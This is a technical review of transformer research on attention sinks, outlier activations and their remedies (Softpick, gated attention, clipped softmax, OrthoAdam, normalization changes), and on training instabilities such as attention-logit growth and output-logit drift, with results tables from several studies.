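Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, designed a replacement for softmax that needs no added position or parameters. For a list of scores $x$, the weight on token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Softpick}(x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(e^{x_i}-1)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j}-1|}$$

Subtracting one from the exponential gives a negative number when the score is negative, and ReLU then sets that weight to zero. Scores of 2, 0.5 and −1 give weights of 0.83, 0.08 and 0, while softmax would give 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. If all the scores are negative, all the weights are zero and the head outputs zero. Negative scores still count in the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. Zuhri and colleagues included them there so that training could still adjust these scores.

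They predicted that sinks would disappear with Softpick because its attention weights don't have to sum to one. They tested this by training two pairs of LLaMA-style models from scratch on educational web text. One model in each pair used softmax and the other used Softpick, with the same training settings. Models in the smaller pair had 340 million parameters each and were trained on 52 billion tokens, while those in the larger pair had 1.8 billion parameters each and were trained on 104 billion tokens.

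| | 340M, softmax | 340M, Softpick | 1.8B, softmax | 1.8B, Softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink rate, threshold 0.3 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science), accuracy | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), accuracy | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| SciQ (science questions), accuracy | 83.2% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| Wikitext, perplexity per word | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |

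At 340 million parameters, Softpick's final training loss was only 0.004 higher than softmax's. At 1.8 billion, the gap was 0.12, or about 13% higher perplexity, and Softpick was less accurate than softmax on every benchmark. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that the attention weights become too small in long texts, or that too many heads stay inactive.

The transfer supported the explanation at both sizes, but Softpick failed as a practical replacement for softmax at 1.8 billion parameters, at least with settings chosen for softmax. Someone who looked only at the loss would have mistaken this failure for evidence against the explanation, which implies nothing about loss.

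The sink rate of 0% may be misleading because Zuhri and colleagues applied the threshold to the raw weights. Softpick weights can sum to far less than one, so a head could put most of its small total on the first token and still not count as having a sink. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling the weights. The attention maps are more convincing evidence. In layer 10 of the smaller softmax model, one head attended almost entirely to the first token on all three sample texts. The corresponding head in the Softpick model attended to nothing on one text and to a few specific tokens on the other two. Zuhri and colleagues see this as a more concrete version of active and dormant heads.

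The two pairs also differed in training, not just size. The 1.8-billion-parameter models were trained with a lower learning rate and on fewer tokens per parameter, and Gu and colleagues had found that low learning rates make sinks rarer. This may be why the larger softmax model had a lower sink rate than the smaller one, although sinks are common in much larger published models.

### Which property of softmax matters

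Unlike softmax, softpick can give a single token a weight of exactly zero, and its weights need not sum to one. To separate the effects of these differences, Zuhri and colleagues tested a rectified softmax that discards negative scores and applies ordinary softmax to the rest. Individual tokens can then have zero weight, but the remaining weights still sum to one. They compared this and other variants in models with 340 million parameters after 10,000 training steps, a tenth of the full run.

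| Attention variant | Sink rate, threshold 0.3 | Can the whole head be silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | Only by using a sink |
| Rectified softmax | 25.6% | Only by using a sink |
| Softmax-plus-one | 16.4% | Yes, if all scores are very low |
| Sink logit | 8.8% | Yes, with a learned threshold |
| Gated attention | 2.0% | Yes, by closing the gate |
| Softpick | 0.0% | Yes, if no score is positive |

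Rectified softmax kept about three quarters of the sinks. Letting a head ignore individual tokens is therefore not enough to remove most sinks, and the main cause must be that the head's attention weights have to sum to one. This supports the part of the explanation about that constraint, but not the further claim that attention and value reinforce each other. In a full-length run, rectified softmax also had a worse Wikitext perplexity than softmax (27.9 against 24.0).

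Zuhri and colleagues also list a "ReLU Softmax" with a sink rate of 4.6%, which complicates this conclusion, but they do not define it clearly. While developing Softpick, they derive another function whose weights sum to one. If that is the variant they mean, a sum-to-one function can avoid most sinks. The comparison is also too short to show much about which variants would still have few sinks after full training.

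Softmax-plus-one and the sink logit made sinks rarer but didn't eliminate them, whereas the learned key added by Gu and colleagues eliminated them at the first token. This may be because a query can directly raise the added position's score when its key is learned, while a fixed score forces the head to lower the scores of all the real tokens instead. This is only a plausible explanation, since the two experiments also differ in model size and data.

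### Gated attention with 15 billion parameters

The largest controlled comparison comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Working mainly in Alibaba's Qwen team, they multiplied the output of each head by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output, $X$ is the normalized residual-stream vector at the current position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The current token therefore determines how much of the head's output passes through, whereas with the value-state gate this depends on the tokens that receive attention.

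They tested more than 30 variants. Most comparisons used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token (2.54 billion out of 15 billion). They trained each variant on 400 billion tokens. They also trained ordinary dense models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. They wanted to find which gates improve performance rather than test mutual reinforcement, but their variants distinguish between several explanations of the sink. They report the average share of attention on the first token instead of the sink rate.

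| Gate in the 15-billion model | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the output, separate for each head and entry | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

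The last gate in the table has the same position and inputs as the best one, but it can at most halve a head's output, and the sink stayed almost as strong as without a gate. If gating removed sinks merely by adding parameters or making the network more flexible, this gate should have removed them too. The result fits the view that the sink lets a head output almost nothing, and that it disappears only when the head has another way to do so.

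The gate shared across heads left a strong sink, which also fits the explanation. Different heads need to be switched off at different positions, and a shared gate can't switch off one head without switching off the others. A gate that is the same for every input left a strong sink too, and it can't switch a head off at some positions and on at others.

The gate on the values cut the share to 29.7%, far less than the gate on the output did. This is the first sign that the value-state gate's success on the toy task might not transfer. The evidence is indirect, because Qiu and colleagues computed their gate from the residual-stream vector at the attended token, not from the value itself. But both gates have the same limitation, which is that a token's gate is equally open for every position that attends to it.

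The gate that never falls below 0.5 did not reduce the sink, yet it achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. The shared gate achieved about 85% of that improvement with 30.1% of attention still on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. A head multiplies by one matrix to compute the values and by another to write its output. Without a non-linear step between them, the two multiplications amount to a single, more limited one. Normalizing each head's output, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847. Most of the improvement in loss can therefore occur without removing the sink, so a lower loss is poor evidence that a sink remedy worked as intended.

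Extra capacity does not explain the improvement either. The best gate added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The version of the gate with one number per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792.

For the long-context test, Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks in long texts, the model without a gate scored 79.5 at that length and the gated model scored 79.8. They then extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that changes how a model encodes position.

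| Text length after stretching | No gate | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 tokens | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 tokens | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 tokens | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The sink seems to do little harm within the context length used in training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model without a gate relies on its sink to regulate attention, and that the sink does not adjust well when the position encoding changes. They offer no theory for this, and they did not run the long-context test with a gate that leaves the sink in place. The gated model's advantage on long contexts could therefore come from some other effect of gating.

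### Sinks and loss across sizes

This table compares each remedy with ordinary attention in the same study. The sink figures are sink rates at a threshold of 0.3, except for gated attention, where they are shares of attention on the first token.

| Remedy | Parameters | Effect on sinks | Effect on loss or perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added key with zero value | 60M | 18.2% to 0.0% at the first token | Loss 0.01 lower |
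| Sigmoid without normalization | 60M | 18.2% to 0.4% | Loss 0.03 lower |
| Value-state gate | 125M | No sink rate in the main results | Perplexity 15.95 to 15.49 |
| Softpick | 340M | 63.4% to 0.0% | Loss 0.004 higher |
| Sigmoid without normalization | 1B | 45.1% to 2.5% | Loss 0.03 higher |
| Softpick | 1.8B | 15.0% to 0.0% | Loss 0.12 higher |
| Gated attention | 15B, of which 2.54B active | 46.7% to 4.8% | Perplexity 6.03 to 5.76 |

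The two remedies that replace softmax did worse relative to it in their larger models than in their smaller ones. Gated attention, which keeps softmax, lowered perplexity at the largest size. Each replacement was tested at only two sizes, with little separate tuning, so these results don't yet establish a trend. But they show that the effect on sinks transferred more reliably than the effect on loss.

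### Evidence from 2026

Wang trained models with eight kinds of attention at four sizes, from 10 million to 350 million parameters, on educational web text. He repeated each run with three random seeds and compared variants that shared a seed. The differences between variants are only around 0.01, so chance variation between runs could otherwise easily hide them.

Wang argues that a gate on the values does two jobs. One is abstention, which lets a head output nothing. The other is noise filtering, which weakens a value because of what it contains. He shows that gating the values is mathematically the same as redistributing the attention weights and then multiplying the head's whole output by

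$$Z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, g_j$$

This factor is small only when the head attends mostly to tokens whose gates are nearly closed. To produce almost no output, the head must therefore still direct its attention to those tokens, so a value gate alone does little to remove the need for a sink.

Wang measured abstention and filtering separately, using a sink logit for abstention and then adding a filtering gate computed from each value. This gate has the same form as the value-state gate.

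| Parameters | Loss reduction from the sink logit | Further reduction from the value gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 |
| 50M | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 |
| 124M | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 |
| 350M | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

The ranges are standard errors. At 10 million parameters most of the benefit came from abstention, and by 50 million the two were about equal. Wang concludes that the apparent reason gates help depends on model size. At 350 million, the standard error for the sink logit is almost as large as the effect, so we can't tell whether the benefit of abstention rises again. But average attention on the phantom position did grow with size, so larger models abstained more.

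Wang also found that a gate determined by each value alone leaves the sink in place, while a mechanism controlled by the query removes it. He reports the same patterns in pretrained models with up to 20 billion parameters. Together with the results for Qiu and colleagues' value gate, this is good evidence that the value-state gate's effect on sinks in the toy model doesn't transfer. Wang's gates started almost fully open, which could have made the sink harder to remove, but the reasoning about $Z_i$ gives a more direct explanation. The failure is evidence against the claim that protecting the sink's value is enough to remove the sink, but the query-controlled gates still support the broader idea that heads use sinks to output almost nothing.

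Wang describes another 2026 experiment, in which Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. A gate computed from the current token's representation eliminated the model's sinks, as it had in the 15-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues concluded that a sink is an implicit gate, which the model stops using once it has an explicit one.

According to Wang, OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned sink logit in every head, and other production models use the output gate of Qiu and colleagues. Use in production is weaker evidence about sinks than the comparisons above, since a laboratory may adopt a remedy just because it lowers the loss.

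## Do remedies for outlier activations work in larger models?

Engineers often worry more about the outlier activations that accompany attention sinks than about the sinks themselves, because the outliers' unusually large values make it hard to run a model in low-precision arithmetic. Gates that let attention heads output nothing have made outliers much smaller in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But some kinds of outlier remain even with these gates, and experiments from 2026 show that sinks and outliers can each occur without the other.

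### Rounding to eight bits

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and energy. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, write it as

$$\hat{x} = s\left(\mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}(x/s) + z;\ 0,\ 2^b-1\right) - z\right)$$

where $b$ is the number of bits, $s$ the distance between neighbouring levels and $z$ the level that stands for zero. The clip function moves anything outside the range to the nearer end. Eight bits give 256 levels, and in the simplest scheme all the activations at one point in the network share the same $s$ and $z$.

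Suppose the activations lie between −1 and 1. The levels then have to cover an interval of length 2, so $s$ is 2/255, or 0.0078, and rounding moves a value by at most about 0.004. If another activation is 100, the levels have to cover −1 to 100, and $s$ rises to 101/255, or 0.396.

| Original value | Rounded, no outlier | Rounded, with one value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.149 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.298 | 0.396 |
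| 0.50 | 0.502 | 0.396 |
| −0.70 | −0.698 | −0.792 |

The ordinary values now have only seven of the 256 levels, and 0.30 and 0.50 have become the same number. An engineer could instead keep the range from −1 to 1, but that would clip the 100 to 1. Bondarenko and colleagues note that earlier studies found that clipping outliers makes a model's predictions much worse.

### Two kinds of outlier

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, whereas outlier features are channels that take unusually large values at most tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found both in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter model. At the first token, the values in channels 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000, and channel 1423 also has large values at most other tokens.

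Giving each token its own step size $s$ protects the other tokens from a massive activation at the first token. This does not help with an outlier feature, because nearly every token has it.

Remedies for attention sinks seem to affect massive activations but not outlier features. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use learned sink logits, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. Qiu and colleagues found outlier features in both, but no prominent massive activations. The largest value in Qwen3-Next's residual stream was 38.5. These models differ from Qwen3-235B in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

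### Size or training recipe

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *GPT3.int8()*, reported that outlier features emerge in models of around 6.7 billion parameters. They handled these by computing the outlier channels at higher precision and everything else in 8 bits. If outliers appear only above a certain size, a smaller model can't test a remedy for them, because it would have few outliers with or without the remedy.

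Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) argued in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that training choices, rather than model size, determine whether outliers appear. They argued that stronger weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient's size) can suppress them. If so, a small model can test a remedy as long as its training recipe produces outliers. But comparisons between sizes become risky, because the effect of a change in recipe could be mistaken for an effect of size or of the remedy.

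Later measurements favour Ahmadian and colleagues. Bondarenko and colleagues found activations of about 735 in a BERT model with only 109 million parameters. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, applying weight decay to the scale parameters of the normalization layers lowered the largest activation from 340 to 88. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that when weight decay was removed at 7 billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275. Outliers may still spread to more layers as models grow, which these figures don't measure. But anyone testing a remedy in a small model can check whether the unmodified version has outliers to remove.

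### Helping heads do nothing

Bondarenko and colleagues derived two remedies from an explanation they developed by studying BERT. More than 97% of the outliers they recorded there occurred at separators, periods and commas. An attention head associated with the worst channel gave almost all its attention to these tokens. Because the tokens' value vectors were small, the head added almost nothing to the residual stream.

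They traced the outliers to this behaviour. To output almost nothing, a head has to concentrate its attention on an uninformative token, and softmax makes that hard. In a text of 128 tokens, one token needs a score 11.8 higher than all the others to leave them a total weight of 0.001, and another 2.3 for each further tenfold reduction. Normalization shrinks large values before they can produce such a gap, so the preceding feed-forward layer has to output very large ones. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap, and the outliers should grow for as long as training continues.

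One remedy, clipped softmax, makes exact zeros possible:

$$\mathrm{clip}\left((\zeta-\gamma)\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma;\ 0,\ 1\right), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.025$, every weight below about 0.024 becomes zero. A clipped weight also passes back no gradient, so it no longer pushes the gap wider during training. The other remedy is an early form of gated attention, with one gate per head computed from the current token.

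A control experiment supports the explanation. Clipped softmax can also produce weights of exactly one when $\zeta$ is above 1, but nothing in the explanation implies that this should help. In BERT, clipping only at one left the largest activation at 741, compared with 735 for ordinary softmax, while clipping only at zero reduced it to 20.

The main results also include kurtosis, which is found by taking each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raising it to the fourth power, and averaging the results. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and can reach thousands when a few extreme values dominate.

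| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109M | Ordinary | 735 | 3,076 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 80 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 39.2 | 201 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125M | Ordinary | 340 | 1,778 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped softmax | 63.2 | 19,728 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 8.7 | 18.9 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
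| OPT, 350M | Ordinary | 253 | 2,689 | 13.19 | 37.52 |
| | Gated | 65.4 | 261 | 13.01 | 14.42 |
| OPT, 1.3B | Ordinary | 428 | 2,756 | 12.13 | 990 |
| | Gated | 67.2 | 444 | 12.21 | 29.95 |

The gate reduced outliers at every size, as predicted. But at 1.3 billion parameters, 8-bit rounding still more than doubled the gated model's perplexity, so the remaining outliers were still quite harmful. Bondarenko and colleagues expected the gate to have the same effect in much larger models but lacked the resources to train them.

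The comparison at 125 million parameters overstates the gate's effect, because the gated model also had weight decay on its normalization layers and the ordinary model did not. The gate alone lowers the largest activation by a factor of about ten. A gate with the same starting value lowered it from 340 to 36 when neither model had this weight decay, and the gate lowered it from 88 to 8.7 when both did.

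Clipped softmax worked in BERT but failed in OPT, and size can't be the reason because the two models are almost the same size. Compared with an ordinary OPT model with the same weight decay, clipping lowered the largest activation from 88 to 63 but raised the kurtosis about ninefold, so the remaining extremes stood out even more from the other values. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this.

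One possible reason is that BERT reads a text in both directions, while a token in OPT can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head with clipped softmax can output zero by spreading its attention so thinly that every weight is clipped to zero. With the chosen settings, this takes at least 41 tokens in BERT and 44 in OPT. Every position in a 128-token BERT text can attend to enough tokens, but the first 43 positions in an OPT text cannot, so the head still needs a token with a small value there. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) reports that a modified clipped softmax works in language models of OPT's type. The remedy therefore seems to have failed because of its details, not because the claim that heads produce outliers in order to do nothing is wrong.

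Bondarenko and colleagues also tried to avoid retraining from scratch by adding gates to an existing OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. After 4,000 steps of further training, the model's largest activation was 50.9, compared with 79.3 after the same training without gates. They also added a penalty on large activations, so the gates may not account for the whole difference.

### Changing the optimizer

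When Guo and colleagues trained their toy model with SGD instead of Adam, it lost its residual-state peaks but kept its sinks. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested a related remedy in larger models in *From Attention to Activation*. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before Adam computes its step sizes, so that each parameter no longer has its own step size as it does in Adam. They trained GPT-2 models of four sizes with both OrthoAdam and softmax-plus-one.

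| Parameters | Kurtosis, Adam and softmax | Kurtosis, OrthoAdam and softmax-plus-one |
|---|---|---|
| 60M | 77.9 | 7.0 |
| 130M | 141.5 | 7.3 |
| 350M | 161.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.4B | 351.0 | 3.0 |

Kurtosis rose with size in the ordinary models, but both changes together reduced it to the value for a normal distribution. Perplexity stayed the same or improved slightly. The changes worked better across sizes than the gate did in OPT, although the two research groups measured different activations.

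We can't tell from these figures how much the optimizer contributed, because both components changed at once. Kaul and colleagues found that softmax-plus-one alone reduced attention to the first token, while activations fell most with both changes. That fits the toy model, which separates sinks from peaks. Softmax-plus-one had a stronger effect here than in Zuhri and colleagues' experiments at 340 million parameters, where it only halved the sink rate.

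A sharper test would change the optimizer and keep ordinary softmax. The toy model predicts that the massive activations would disappear and the sinks would stay. One suitable optimizer is Muon, which orthogonalizes the update to a whole weight matrix instead of scaling each parameter separately. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* with the aim of producing robust 4-bit models.

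Adam alone is not enough to produce large outliers. Qiu and colleagues kept Adam and greatly reduced the outliers by changing the architecture. In the toy model, too, ReLU attention prevented the peaks even with Adam. The optimizer may allow a channel to keep growing, but something in the architecture has to make that growth useful.

### Sinks without massive activations

In the small-model accounts, a head that needs to output nothing attends to a sink, and the sink gets its high attention score from a massive activation. If massive activations were necessary for these high scores, removing the activations would also remove the sinks.

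Sun and colleagues first worked out how a massive activation helps a sink in existing models. An early feed-forward layer adds huge values to a few channels of the first token, and these stay in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them. Each attention layer normalizes its input. If a vector has 4,096 entries, two of them equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1, normalization reduces the two large entries to about 45 and the others to about 0.05. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so all tokens with such values have nearly the same key. A head can easily learn to direct its spare attention to a key that barely changes.

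They then trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each.

| Variant | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
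| Gate per head, computed from the current representation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate per head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Dynamic Tanh squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel can't shrink the others. Dynamic Tanh and the two other changes to normalization cut the largest activation by 86% to 98%, but the sinks remained. This contradicts the step in Bondarenko and colleagues' argument where they claim that a sink requires enormous values. The toy results fit this finding better. Zeroing a layer of a trained toy model removed its sink, but that model had no chance to learn another way of making one, and the toy model trained with SGD had sinks without peaks.

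The last row shows the reverse. When Sun and colleagues left early positions out of the training loss, sinks became rare but the largest activation grew tenfold. Massive activations must therefore have some cause or use besides supporting sinks.

The gates leave the start of the chain intact. A gate that responds to the current representation removed most of the sinks and nearly all of the excess activation, while a fixed gate left most of the sinks in place, as the Qwen team had found at 15 billion parameters. Sinks and excess activation can each occur without the other, but apparently neither is necessary when heads can shut off their own output.

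The results gave less support to the prediction that outliers keep growing. Training the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised its sink rate to 63.3%, but its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. The steady growth that Guo and colleagues saw in OLMo evidently doesn't happen in all models.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, moved sinks and outliers in opposite directions with a single intervention. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes it with other tokens. In their account, the next feed-forward layers detect this unmixed signal and amplify it until the first token stands out. Their remedy, force-sink masking, marks the token directly by reserving 16 of the 2,048 channels for it. The mask sets those channels to zero for every other token and sets the first token's remaining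 channels to zero. The network can then distinguish the first token without a large value.

In models with about 1.4 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the mask raised the sink rate from 54.1% to 71.3% at the lowest learning rate and from 33.2% to 76.4% at the highest. The residual-stream vectors were still much shorter than in the ordinary model.

Peng and colleagues also argue that forming a sink early helps training. At the lowest learning rate, the mask raised average benchmark accuracy from 52.3% to 54.6%. But a gated model with a sink rate of 0.5% did equally well, which is evidence against a benefit from sinks themselves. After 100 billion tokens, the advantage was gone. The ordinary model scored 61.6%, and the masked models scored 61.1% with 16 reserved channels and 61.9% with 32. The mask may have sped up early training without improving final accuracy.

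### Outliers that rescale everything else

Outlier features need a different explanation, since they appear at nearly all tokens and persist in models without sinks. Qiu and colleagues propose that they control the size of the other channels. The usual normalization step, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each channel by a learned scale. A large value in one channel increases the divisor and so shrinks all the others. If the outlier makes up a share $r$ of the length of the vector $h$, and its own learned scale is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest scale $\lambda_{\max}$, then

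$$\lVert \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) \rVert_{\mathrm{rms}} \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

When $\epsilon$ is negligible, an outlier with $r = 0.6$ limits the output to 80% of its maximum size, and one with $r = 0.95$ limits it to 31%. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, the outlier channel's learned scale fell as low as 0.004, while most others were close to 1. The outlier thus shrinks the other channels, and its small scale then nearly removes it from the output, much as an attention sink takes weight but contributes a tiny value.

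If the explanation is right, clipping the outliers should do harm, but moving their function elsewhere should not. Qiu and colleagues tested this in 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. One remedy, PreAffine, multiplies each channel by a learned factor just before normalization, so that parameters can supply the large value. The other, GatedNorm, rescales the channels after normalization with gates that depend on the input.

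| Variant | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary, clipped at 100 | Training diverged | |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention with PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention with GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

All the differences have the predicted sign. The loss differences are only a few thousandths, which could be chance variation between runs, so the divergence and the activation sizes are stronger evidence. With gated attention, training did not diverge even with clipping at 10, which suggests that the ordinary model depends on its outliers mainly through attention.

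They also suggest that gated feed-forward layers, whose success Shazeer had left unexplained, work well partly because they can produce large outliers. SwiGLU, the common version, produces larger outliers than the version with a sigmoid gate, and in the ordinary model it had the lower loss (1.964 against 1.975). With gated attention, the sigmoid version did just as well (1.955 against SwiGLU's 1.957).

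Both remedies also removed the persistent outlier channel in the 24.6-billion-parameter models, all of which had gated attention. Removing the channel did not automatically bring the benefit for low-precision arithmetic.

| Model with 24.6B parameters | Average benchmark score | Score after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 52.7 | 51.2 |
| With PreAffine | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| With GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.6 |

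PreAffine reduced the largest activation in the residual stream from 1,960 to 988, yet rounding harmed the model more than it harmed the one without PreAffine. The large values had moved into the normalization step. A researcher who checked only the residual stream would have expected PreAffine to make rounding less harmful.

Qiu and colleagues call this kind of rescaling essential for training, whereas Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations can be removed without harming the model. Dynamic Tanh, which makes such rescaling impossible, left perplexity unharmed in the 7-billion-parameter model but raised the loss of the 2-billion-parameter model from 1.964 to 2.216. The learning rate may explain the conflict. Sun and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0043 for their ordinary model but had to lower the rate to 0.0005 with Dynamic Tanh, because training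 diverged even at 0.001. Adding gated attention made training stable again at the original rate. Outliers may therefore matter for fast, stable training at high learning rates but much less at low ones. Training models of one size with and without Dynamic Tanh, at both learning rates, would test this.

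## Do cures for training instability carry over from small runs to large ones?

If the learning rate is too high, training diverges, meaning that the loss climbs and doesn't recover. When a large run diverges, it wastes a lot of computing. Two kinds of divergence have remedies that work in models from a few million to many billions of parameters. Engineers found both remedies in large models and researchers later tried them in small ones, so most of the evidence is about transfer from large models to small ones. Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters, is an example of a remedy being transferred from a smaller model to a larger one.

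### Attention logits that grow

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) encountered one of these instabilities in image models with about 8 billion parameters, described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. The loss diverged after a few thousand training steps. The attention logits, the scores that go into softmax, had become so large that nearly all of a token's attention went to a single token.

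Suppose an attention head gives two tokens logits of 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the queries and keys both become ten times longer, the logits become 200 and 100, and the second weight drops to about $10^{-44}$. The gradient that reaches the logits is proportional to the product of the two weights, which falls from 0.20 to practically zero, so training can no longer correct the attention weights.

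The remedy, query-key normalization, rescales both vectors before the dot product:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathrm{LN}(XW^Q)\,\mathrm{LN}(XW^K)^{\top}\right)$$

Here $X$ holds the layer's inputs, $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are the matrices that compute queries and keys, and $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales each vector so that its entries have a root-mean-square size of one. A vector with $d$ entries then has length $\sqrt{d}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 11.3 for a head with 128 entries. Many versions also multiply each entry by a learned gain, which loosens this limit. The 8-billion-parameter model no longer diverged with this normalization, which Dehghani and colleagues also used in their final 22-billion-parameter model.

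In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest why attention logits are the first values to become too large. Most activations grow in proportion to one parameter matrix, but an attention logit depends on the product of two. When both matrices double, the logits quadruple. As this explanation implies, the queries and keys in failing runs grew longer without pointing in more similar directions. The instability also occurred when a squared ReLU replaced softmax, so softmax's vanishing gradient can't be the only cause.

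### Output logits that drift

The other instability involves the last softmax, which turns the model's output logits $y$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}, \qquad \log p_i = y_i - \log Z$$

Adding the same number to every output logit leaves every probability unchanged. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't keep the logits at a particular level, and they can drift far from the log probabilities. Each logit differs from its log probability by $\log Z$.

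*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) traces the resulting trouble to rounding errors, which the exponential in the softmax magnifies. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers with magnitudes between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If the logits drift to around −300, two tokens whose probabilities differ by a factor of five can be stored with the same logit.

According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers identified this drift while training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They added a penalty called z-loss to the training loss:

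$$\mathcal{L}_z = 10^{-4}\,(\log Z)^2$$

The penalty is 0.01 when $\log Z$ is −10 and 1 when it is −100, so it hardly affects a model whose logits stay close to the log probabilities. Output embedding centering more directly removes the drift shared by all the logits. Each token has a vector called its output embedding, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's final vector. Subtracting the average output embedding from every output embedding after each training step keeps the average logit at zero, whatever the final vector is.

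A value of $\log Z$ near zero doesn't prove that the output layer is working properly. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) reports that training with z-loss can keep the z-loss value low while the output layer amplifies gradients as much as before, or more.

### The same failures in small models

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced both failures by raising the learning rate. They trained GPT-2-style models with a few million to 4.8 billion parameters, by default for 100,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens of web text. They compared seven peak learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3, and summarised each model size with a measure called learning-rate sensitivity:

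$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta \in [a,b]}\left[\min(\ell(\eta),\, \ell_0) - \ell^*\right]$$

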